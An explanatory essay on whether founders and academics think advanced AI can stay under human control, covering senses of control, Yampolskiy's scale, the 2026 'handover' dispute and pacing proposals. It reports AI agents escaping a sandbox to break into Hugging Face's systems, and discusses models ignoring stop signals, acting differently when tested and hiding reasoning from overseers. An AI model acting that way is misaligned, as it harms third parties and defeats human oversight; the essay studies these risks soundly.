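# Founders and academics on whether advanced AI can be kept under human control

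## Who is being compared, and what they agree on

Since the early 2020s, a few companies have built artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write, program and help with research, and several of these companies intend to build systems more capable than people. The mathematician Alan Turing raised the question of whether people could still direct, correct and stop such systems in a 1951 lecture, and it has since become a practical one. The founders and chief executives of the companies building these systems have often said with confidence that they can keep advanced AI under human control, but many university researchers doubt it.

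Founders and academics can't be neatly divided by whether they have something to sell, because each group has internal disagreements and some people have belonged to both. Founders disagree with one another, and several voiced doubts of their own in the autumn of 2026. Some academics expect people to lose control of AI, while others think this worry draws attention away from nearer harms. A number of the best-known figures have worked in both industry and academia, so any comparison must first establish who belongs to which group.

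### The basic terms

Advanced AI covers today's strongest general models and anything stronger, including hypothetical systems. These models are large programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text and other data, and can translate, write code or answer questions without a separate design for each task. The most extreme case is superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about whether and when anyone will build one. A claim about controlling advanced AI may therefore be about a current product or a machine that may never exist, and two people can seem to contradict each other when they are thinking of different systems.

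An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, without approval at each step. *Are we losing control of AI?* in The Straits Times recounts an incident of July 2026 that made the word "agent" familiar to newspaper readers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing a swarm of agents in a "sandbox", a computing environment meant to have no internet connection. The agents exploited a flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said the agents targeted Hugging Face's database for secret information they could use in the test.

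Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people intend or value. It failed obviously in July, when agents attacked another company though nobody had asked them to. It can also fail more subtly. People leave most of an instruction's limits unstated, so a system may follow the instruction to the letter in a way they would have forbidden if they had thought of it. Alignment is different from control, because whether a system shares people's aims doesn't determine whether they can switch it off.

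### The people

Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI and is its chief executive. Dario Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and now runs it. Elon Musk also helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, which is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. He has repeatedly warned that AI could become impossible to control, as NDTV noted in an article on such warnings, but he continues to build it. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and still runs it, now as Google's AI laboratory. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, later started Inflection AI and then moved to Microsoft to head its AI division. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook, now Meta, and Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, which designs the chips that much of the industry depends on. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's hired chief executive, is the only one of the eight who founded none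 of these companies. He is included because he answers for what his company builds, as the others do.

Among the academics, Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal did much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind all the systems mentioned so far. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. These four fear that people may lose control of AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, his frequent co-author, are instead sceptical of founders because they think the industry and its most alarmed critics both overestimate what AI is about to do.

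These fourteen people are important because journalists and legislators listen to them, but their fame also makes them a poor sample. Finding out what ordinary researchers in companies and universities believe requires surveys.

### Sorting people who have been on both sides

In this comparison, a founder is someone who founded or runs a company that builds advanced AI or its hardware. An academic is a researcher speaking from a university or public research post. Someone who has been both is classified by the post they held when speaking, though this rule has some awkward cases.

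Hinton spent most of his career as a professor. In 2013 he sold Google a small company he had set up with two students, and he worked part-time at Google for the next ten years. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence public warning, as an emeritus professor of the University of Toronto. He had recently left Google to speak more freely about the risks of AI, according to Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*. From then on he counts as an academic. His reason for leaving is also a good argument for the rule, because if a post at Google made it harder for him to speak, his public remarks as an employee may not reflect what he thought at the time. But the rule doesn't account for what he kept after leaving, which included his knowledge from inside the company and the proceeds of the sale.

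Yann LeCun is harder to place because he was a professor at New York University throughout the years he led AI research at Facebook and then served as Meta's chief AI scientist. He later left Meta to found a company. When someone holds both an academic and a company post, it seems right to classify them by the company post, since the company has a stake in what its chief scientist says in public. But LeCun neither founded nor ran Meta, so for those years he is a company scientist and strictly belongs to neither group. Since then he has been a founder. His view that intelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves is much older than his company, so his move gave the founders a confident voice without any change of opinion. An apparent trend in a list of quotations may therefore only reflect speakers moving between jobs.

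Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, for AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Center for AI Safety listed him and Amodei as signatories under "AI Scientists", and Altman under "Other Notable Figures". All three clearly count as founders here because they were chief executives when they signed. The comparison is between people in different positions of responsibility, not between businessmen and scientists. Some of the most confident people in industry and some of the most worried have the same scientific training as their critics.

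### What AI systems can do in late 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days in November 2026, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The strongest systems are best at work whose success a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, because developers can train them by rewarding attempts that pass the check. They are weaker where success is slow to show or hard to define. OpenAI's own estimate, in *Research acceleration* (2026), is that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Outside testers have found the same unevenness.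 According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The result did not surprise Kapoor, whom the article describes as an incoming professor at Berkeley. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tried six models on tasks from the institute's real work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

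AI research matters more to the dispute about control than any other kind of work. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human involvement. The worry is that each generation would arrive sooner than the last, and that the people who should check it would have less time and a weaker understanding of how it was made. OpenAI uses the term more broadly, for the process by which AI speeds up the development of later AI. Recursive self-improvement has begun in that broad sense but has some way to go in the narrow one, since OpenAI also reports that people remain central to its research.

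It is hard to tell from outside how far this has gone. The most direct attempt to find out is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent eleven weeks at the company. They concluded that progress there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The newsletter thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to the use of AI in research. On a simple reading of the central figures, progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

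Readers cannot check the result, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, as METR discloses, removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a person would need, and that length had been doubling about every four months. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is messier than the tasks in such tests. By his analysis, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in the company's own work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. The two findings can both be true, since models may be improving faster on problems with a clear answer while the rest of a researcher's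 job holds them back. Neither finding shows how long that would last.

### The statement that both groups signed

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree to it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. In the preamble, the organisers said that people found it hard to talk about the most severe risks, and that the organisers wanted to publicise how many experts took those risks seriously.

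The statement was short enough for both founders and academics to sign. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman, who was then at Inflection AI, signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and more than a hundred professors of AI. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which also notes that executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had signed but no leader of Meta had. The disagreement on this point was between companies, and the heads of three leading laboratories agreed with the academics who would become their best-known critics.

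Those who signed accepted only that AI poses some risk of human extinction and that reducing the risk deserves priority. They could still disagree about how large the risk is. Governments give priority to preventing nuclear war without expecting one this year, and a signatory could put the chance of extinction at one in a hundred or one in two. They could also disagree about whether developers can control what they build. The word "mitigating" implies that the risk can be reduced, but refusing to build the most dangerous systems would reduce it just as surely as building them with care. A founder could therefore sign believing that his company would manage the danger, given enough effort and some help from governments, while a professor could sign believing that no company can.

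The risk of extinction from AI is also different from the risk of losing control of it. The Straits Times describes three ways researchers and industry leaders imagine AI could cause catastrophic harm. An AI system might develop an objective that conflicts with people's, or it might cause harm while pursuing a goal people gave it. People might also use a capable system to cause harm on purpose, for example to design a biological weapon, in which case the system would be doing exactly what its users told it to do.

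## What keeping an AI under human control can mean

If a developer trains an AI system to refuse to help design biological weapons, and it helps a user design one anyway, the system is under the user's control but not the developer's. So whether an AI system is under human control depends on which people are meant to control it and what they need to be able to make it do. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines control very generally, as the ability of one system to influence another so as to bring about the outcomes the first wants. Founders and academics could probably all accept this definition, since it leaves open how much influence is enough and whose wants count. People who talk about controlling AI have meant at least six different things by it, and a system can be under control in some of these senses but not others.

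### Six senses of "control"

In the most basic sense, keeping an AI under human control means that people can stop it when they choose and that it stays stopped. Closing the window usually stops a chatbot, but an agent that had copied itself onto computers its developer doesn't run would be much harder to stop. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, looked for evidence that models released up to mid-2025 could copy themselves in this way, and found conflicting evidence in the two studies they reviewed. The system also has to not resist being stopped. *Position* (2026) warns that a model may behave as people prefer in ordinary use and still not obey a stop signal, so everyday good behaviour is weak evidence that it will stop when told to.

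Keeping an AI under human control can also mean that it follows instructions. For example, an assistant asked to delete last year's drafts deletes those drafts and nothing else. But the developer and the user may give conflicting instructions. As Uuk and colleagues point out, a system that does what its developer intends may refuse a user's request, which gives the developer more control and the user less. To satisfy every user, a company would have to give up its own control over what the system does.

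Being able to stop or instruct a system is of little use to someone who can't tell what it is doing. Control can also mean oversight, in which people can see what a system does and correct it. This requires understanding as well as access. A bank has oversight of a lending system if its staff can discover that the system rejects good applicants from one district, find out why, and fix the fault. AI developers try to do something similar by reading the reasoning that a model writes out while it solves a problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has explained that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. People could still stop a model in that case, but they would be less able to tell when they should.

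Some people would be content with a system that acts well even if nobody could overrule it. For example, an AI system might run every treatment in a hospital, give patients the care they would have chosen, and accept no orders from doctors. The patients would have what they want, but they would have no remedy if the system's aims changed or had never been quite what they seemed. It is a stretch to call this control, but it enters the debate because its results are hard to distinguish from those of control while everything goes well.

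People keep political authority over AI if their governments, courts and elections settle what AI systems may decide and can take a decision back. A city council that lets software time its traffic lights but decides for itself which streets to close has kept its authority, even if no councillor understands the software. Conversely, voters might have no say in what a machine governing their country does, even if engineers can stop, instruct and correct it.

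Human control also raises the question of which people hold the authority. A dictator with perfectly obedient AI would have control in most of the senses above, while everyone else would have none. In September 2026, Altman distinguished losing control of the future to AI from a world in which one person or company uses a powerful AI to impose its views on everyone else, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas* (2026). Nadella supported slowing AI development, provided that a handful of organisations could not control the slowdown. Amodei had earlier said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*.

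### Control and alignment

Control, unlike alignment, is about what people can do if a system's aims turn out to be wrong. Uuk and colleagues argue that alignment with the developers' aims is sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong enough safety measures might contain a system with bad aims. They add that researchers dispute whether any measures could be strong enough to contain a highly capable system.

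Researchers have long divided safety methods into two kinds. Some limit what a system can do, for example by confining it to a restricted environment or adding a shut-off mechanism, while others try to give it aims that make harm unlikely. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) reports general agreement that such limits are at best a temporary measure against superintelligence. If so, founders who promise control over superintelligence may be relying on different methods from those who promise it over today's models, even if they use the same words.

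It is less clear that alignment is always sufficient for control. Uuk and colleagues write that a perfectly aligned system will remain controllable. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and Brockman argue in an essay of 30 November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. Both claims can be true if they use "control" in different senses. A system that shares its developers' aims will presumably stop when they tell it to, if they want to be able to stop it. But developers who can't follow its work won't know whether to tell it to stop or what to ask for instead, so its obedience will be less useful to them.

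Controllability and alignment also call for different evidence. Engineers can test a stop button by pressing it, but they can't test a system's aims as directly, because they see only its behaviour, and very different aims can produce the same behaviour for a long time. The button test isn't conclusive either, since a system might stop when it recognises a test and resist when it doesn't. Still, a claim of controllability requires less trust than a claim of alignment alone, because other people can test whether the controls work.

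### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, divides control into types by how much a system interprets what people tell it. His example is a passenger in a smart self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, the car stops immediately when told to, even in the middle of a motorway. The passenger has the final say and the result is easy to predict, but nothing protects the passenger from a careless or badly worded order. Under implicit control, the car applies some common sense and pulls over at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder. That avoids a collision, but the passenger gives up a little authority because the car now judges what counts as safe. The passenger may have a good reason to stop at once that the car can't detect, such as smoke coming from the engine.

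Under aligned control, the car works out why the passenger probably gave the order. It infers that the passenger is looking for a toilet and drives on to the first rest stop. This saves people from spelling out everything they want, which is much of what makes a good assistant useful. But it depends on the guess being right, and a passenger who was about to be sick would have been better off if the car had stopped on the hard shoulder. It also makes faults harder to recognise, because the passenger may not be able to tell whether the car is ignoring an order or has found a better way to fulfil it.

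Under delegated control, the car takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because its model of the passenger predicts that a workout would do them good. The passenger may end up healthier than under any of the other arrangements, but has no say. Yampolskiy accepts that the AI is in control here, so "delegated control" means that people have given control away. He adds that losing control in this way need not be catastrophic, since it means only that people are no longer in charge.

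The four kinds form a scale. As a system gets more freedom to interpret people's orders, it can better protect them from their own mistakes, but their orders determine less of what it does. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both", and uses the scale to argue that complete and safe control is impossible. Uuk and colleagues use the scale more narrowly, to define loss of control as a failure of implicit or aligned control, in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They also rename aligned control "intention-based", because "alignment" usually means something broader.

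The trade-off is real, but the scale leaves out whether the passenger can reject the car's interpretation. Suppose the car heads for the rest stop and the passenger says "No, here." If the car then pulls over, the passenger is still in charge, however much the car guessed before, but not if it drives on. Yampolskiy's scheme would classify both cases as aligned control until that moment. Even a car that chose the gym unprompted would be fairly harmless if it had a brake pedal that always worked. The four kinds of control describe how a system responds to instructions, but not whether people can stop it or see what it is doing, or who should give the orders.

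### A veto that nobody uses

Suppose a government takes advice from an AI system on taxes, hospitals and defence. The law lets ministers overrule the system whenever they like, and in ten years they never have. Their legal right is intact, but it is unclear whether they still control what the government does.

A power can be real even if nobody uses it. Most passengers never pull a train's emergency cord, but the train would stop if they did. The British monarch can legally refuse assent to a bill, but no monarch has done so since 1708, and nobody concludes that the monarch decides what becomes law. The two powers differ in what would happen if somebody tried to use them. Similarly, whether ministers control the AI adviser depends on whether they would find out that its advice was bad and could then act against it.

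The ten years of approvals could have several explanations. Ministers may have had capable staff who checked the advice and found it good, in which case they exercised oversight throughout. Or the advice may have become too complicated to check, so that ministers approved it because refusing would have been a guess. They could still stop the system in that case, but they could no longer see and correct what it did. Or they may have understood the advice but been unable to refuse it because every department had come to depend on the system. Yampolskiy quotes a passage about such dependence from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. Kaczynski expected people to become so dependent on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide". A government in that position would be free to turn the system off but unable to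 do so in practice.

The adviser's behaviour makes the record still harder to interpret. If the system had learned which advice ministers accept, it would offer more of it. Ministers might then be shaping policy without ever using their veto, as a manager's known preferences shape the proposals her staff bring her. The system might equally have learned how to win approval for what it was going to recommend anyway. In both cases, ministers would agree with it every time.

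Several writers have worried that people could lose control of AI without anyone seizing it. Uuk and colleagues report that the International AI Safety Report calls this passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions because of competition or trust, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for them to oversee. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI that replaces human labour and thinking can weaken even explicit means of control such as voting. Altman described a similar loss at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025. According to The Washington Times (2025), he imagined a society that has to rely on AI it can't really understand and veers off in a strange direction, without malice on anyone's part.

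The legal right to overrule an AI system gives ministers political authority only in law. To make it effective, they also need, at a minimum, people who can judge the system's advice without its help and a way to govern without it. A government could check for both by having its own staff work through a sample of decisions unaided and by running a department without the system for a week. These exercises would take time and money, and would look more wasteful with each year of good advice.

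### The dispute over a "handover" in November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, executives began arguing in public about whether people should give control to AI, rather than whether AI might take it. In October, Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies long-term futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he said people share this view because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they like it. In early November, Altman wrote that people should not give superintelligence control of the future. According to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*, he also opposed a future in which people do whatever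 tasks AI systems consider worth rewarding.

Alexandr Wang, who founded the data-labelling company Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer, joined in on 22 November. A mathematician had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, made with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Wang took this as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote in a post quoted by NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'*.

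Three days later, Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for Axios that these remarks were aimed at a view held by some Anthropic employees. People familiar with the company's internal discussions told her these employees agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason, she writes, that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should prefer once statistics show they are safer. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

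The evidence about Anthropic's staff is thin. Mills relies on unnamed sources and doesn't say how many employees hold the view, and "a consensus among some" could mean a handful of people. She also cites an old product slide, made public in litigation, that contains the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box", but a slogan doesn't establish company policy. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, gives some support. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was the only outcome he could foresee after superintelligence, though not the one he preferred. He was making a prediction, while the view Mills reports is partly a recommendation. Someone can expect people to lose authority without wanting it, so reports that AI researchers expect a handover are poor evidence that they want one.

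Amodei replied on X the same day, and NDTV Profit reproduced the whole post. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, and thinks that even if it were true, people should not trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He said the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

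He then accused the article of confusing government with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He described his views on automating tasks as mixed. Automation can save many lives, but it may eliminate jobs faster than people can adapt, and people may prefer to do some things themselves even when a machine does them better. He thought limits might be needed on using AI to build the next AI, because giving it too much autonomy might produce systems that improve faster than people can control. He was also wary of relying on AI for alignment research, since people may not be able to trust its work. He wanted no single decision-maker to settle such questions. Governments would make some choices, and companies and individuals would make others.

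This clearly rejects political rule by AI, but it doesn't deal with everything that Mills quoted. AFP reported in The Straits Times (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*) that Amodei did not address his previous remarks. That is slightly unfair, because he did defend his statement that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, and pointed out that he had put his company at risk by refusing to let its existing models be used for them. But he did not address his remark to The New York Times in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. Nor did he mention his 2024 essay, which raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Altman seems to have had this passage in mind in early November.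 Amodei had presented this as one possibility among several, and had said that the distribution could derive from human values. Even so, deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, and it is hard to treat it as a task like driving.

The speakers meant different things by control. Altman, in his November posts, and Wang, in his sentence about a handover, were writing about political authority, which they said people should not agree to give up. Elsewhere in his essay, Wang wrote about whether people would be able to keep control. He found it hard to imagine them keeping it over recursive self-improvement without constraints, as quoted in News' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), and in that case they would lose oversight without having consented to it. The Anthropic employees in Mills's report, if she describes them correctly, would accept a system that acts well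 even though nobody could overrule it. Amodei defended political authority but allowed a good deal of delegation beneath it. Free will, which gave the Axios article its headline, is a separate matter, since people under a dictator have as much of it as anyone else.

Once these senses are separated, Altman, Wang and Amodei agree on more than their exchange suggests. All three want people to keep political authority, and all three think that AI systems improving themselves without limits could get out of control. The sharpest disagreement may be between Amodei and some of his own staff, over whether people should keep the final say in areas where a machine would decide better. Amodei says legitimacy matters more than performance, but these staff reportedly think that isn't always so.

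Amodei and his critics do differ over whether delegating tasks leads to giving up government. Mills's critics fear a slippery slope, and Ball gives the best account of how it might work. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which presents his own views rather than the company's, Ball imagines a firm whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than any human competitor. Its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to those systems, and so do the owners of every other firm. Each step automates a task, which Amodei would judge case by case, yet at the end people no longer direct the economy. Amodei's preference for spreading these choices among many decision-makers doesn't meet this worry, because thousands of separate choices can lead to that outcome without anyone having to approve it.

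Altman and Amodei also differ over how capable AI should become. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how smart superintelligence may get relative to people, which could rise as confidence in safety grows. Amodei's reply focused on the development process and suggested limits on building AI without meaningful human supervision. If developers slowly built a system that no person could understand, and supervised the work well, they might satisfy Amodei's condition but still break Altman's limit, because Altman sees the gap in understanding as itself a threat to control.

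Amodei ended by accusing some AI chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, which it says put it at a real disadvantage against competitors. Wang, in a later post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), cites Meta's delay of its Muse model and Zuckerberg's call for laboratories to use most of their computing power for customers rather than for recursive self-improvement. These examples go beyond slogans, but they concern how companies train and release models, while Amodei's complaint was about how much work the finished products take over from people. That complaint has some merit, since OpenAI sells agents for much the same purposes as Anthropic does, but it applies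 to Anthropic too. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market listing documents that each new version of Claude directly accelerates the development of the next.

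## What founders have said about control

Some founders say the danger of losing control of AI is made up, and some say developers will learn to control AI as they build it. Some say nobody should build AI that people can't control, or that people can keep control only if development slows down. Another possible view is that nobody can control a superintelligence, so its makers should give it good values. Several of these views are compatible, and Altman and Amodei have each expressed more than one since 2023.

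### The danger is made up

Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reported in September that Huang had called the worries about AI "made up". The phrase doesn't show which worries he meant. If he meant that AI agents never attack anyone unless told to, he was already wrong, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. If he meant that people will never lose control of a superintelligence, nobody can check yet. If he was including the risk of extinction, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman had disagreed with him in 2023, when they signed the statement on it.

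Huang also said that an AI slowdown will not happen, according to Business Today. He was predicting what companies and governments will do, and he could be right even if the danger is real.

### Developers will solve control as they go

In February 2023, Altman wrote in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the company wanted to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, by releasing successively more powerful systems and gaining experience running them in the real world. He thought a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one, and that releasing weaker versions first would make developers less likely to have only "one shot to get it right". This approach is usually called iterative deployment. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, for example, its developer can correct the fault before anyone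 builds a system that runs hospitals.

Altman distinguished how soon AGI arrives from how quickly AI improves after that. Many people at OpenAI, he wrote, thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because the world's stock of computer chips keeps growing. If researchers discovered how to build AGI late, they could immediately run it on a huge stock of chips, and progress might be very sudden. An earlier discovery would leave them fewer spare chips, so progress would be slower and people would have more time to learn from experience how to make AI safe. This argument gave a company that wanted to build AGI quickly a safety reason for doing so, but it depends on the assumption that an early start leads to slow improvement.

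In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed systems beyond AGI in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that AI might conceivably surpass experts in most fields within ten years, and they thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported that they also wanted the public to decide democratically on the limits and goals of such systems.

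Two months later, Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, wrote in the company's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". Developers at the time aligned their models largely by rewarding them for answers that people preferred. This works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones, and Sutskever and Leike expected that people would not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves.

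They planned for OpenAI to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to do far more of this research than people could. Because people would find some of the system's work hard to judge, other AI systems would help them judge it. Researchers would also use automated searches to look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the system's internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some models to have bad aims and check that their methods caught the worst cases. This would test the methods only on problems that researchers think to create, so they might still miss a kind of problem that nobody has thought of.

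OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem, and gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve it. Sutskever and Leike were optimistic but said success wasn't guaranteed. They added that solving the problem would include convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that they had solved it. Unlike most founders' claims about control, theirs has a deadline and outside judges.

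Both men left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Altman and Brockman replied that there is "no proven playbook for how to navigate the path to AGI" and that empirical understanding can help, Neowin reported in *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. This repeated the argument of February 2023. Throughout these years, OpenAI was confident that researchers would find a way to control superintelligence, but it never claimed that they had.

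### Only controllable AI is worth building

In September 2026, Nadella said superintelligence is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and is under human control, as Business Today reported. OpenAI had written earlier that year in *Built for broad benefit* that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". In November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to commit to the same. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely.

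These commitments don't depend on whether control is possible. Someone who thinks nobody could ever control a superintelligence can agree with Nadella and conclude that nobody should build one, while someone who thinks control is easy can agree and keep building. The commitments only restrain a company if it can discover in time that it is about to lose control. That may be difficult, since the clearest evidence that a system can't be controlled might appear only after someone has built it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he thinks he would notice and stop if it couldn't.

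### People can keep control if development slows down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control them. The other was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He thought a swarm of agents with equally bad aims but greater abilities could do catastrophic damage, and worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet by infecting huge numbers of computers. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

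Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-like access so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need help from governments because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

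He insisted that slowing down is useful only if developers use the time well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he had in mind: running training and monitoring more carefully, alignment research, better testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

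On 30 November, in the second part of the essay, Amodei outlined a law to slow AI development, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in detail. Companies would have to assess a new model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block the training, internal use or release of any that posed an unacceptable risk. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, but could use it for safety work immediately.

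Anthropic adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, which Amodei says it may lengthen. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström (2026), a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, calls the 14 days inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that AI would reach the level he fears after six more generations of Claude. On this assumption, Anthropic's own rule would provide a total of 84 days. The law Amodei wants, with waits of 60 to 90 days, could provide 360 to 540 days, about the lower end of the year or two he hoped for in September. These figures may be too high, since a company could spend part of each wait on development work that doesn't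 need the new model.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published their proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people. It would require developers to show they have adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on a 22 November essay in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for shared measures of progress. Shared rules would let a company be cautious without falling behind its competitors.

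The measure they favour is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N words and, before seeing each word, estimates the probability of every word that could come next. If it gave the words that actually came next probabilities of p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

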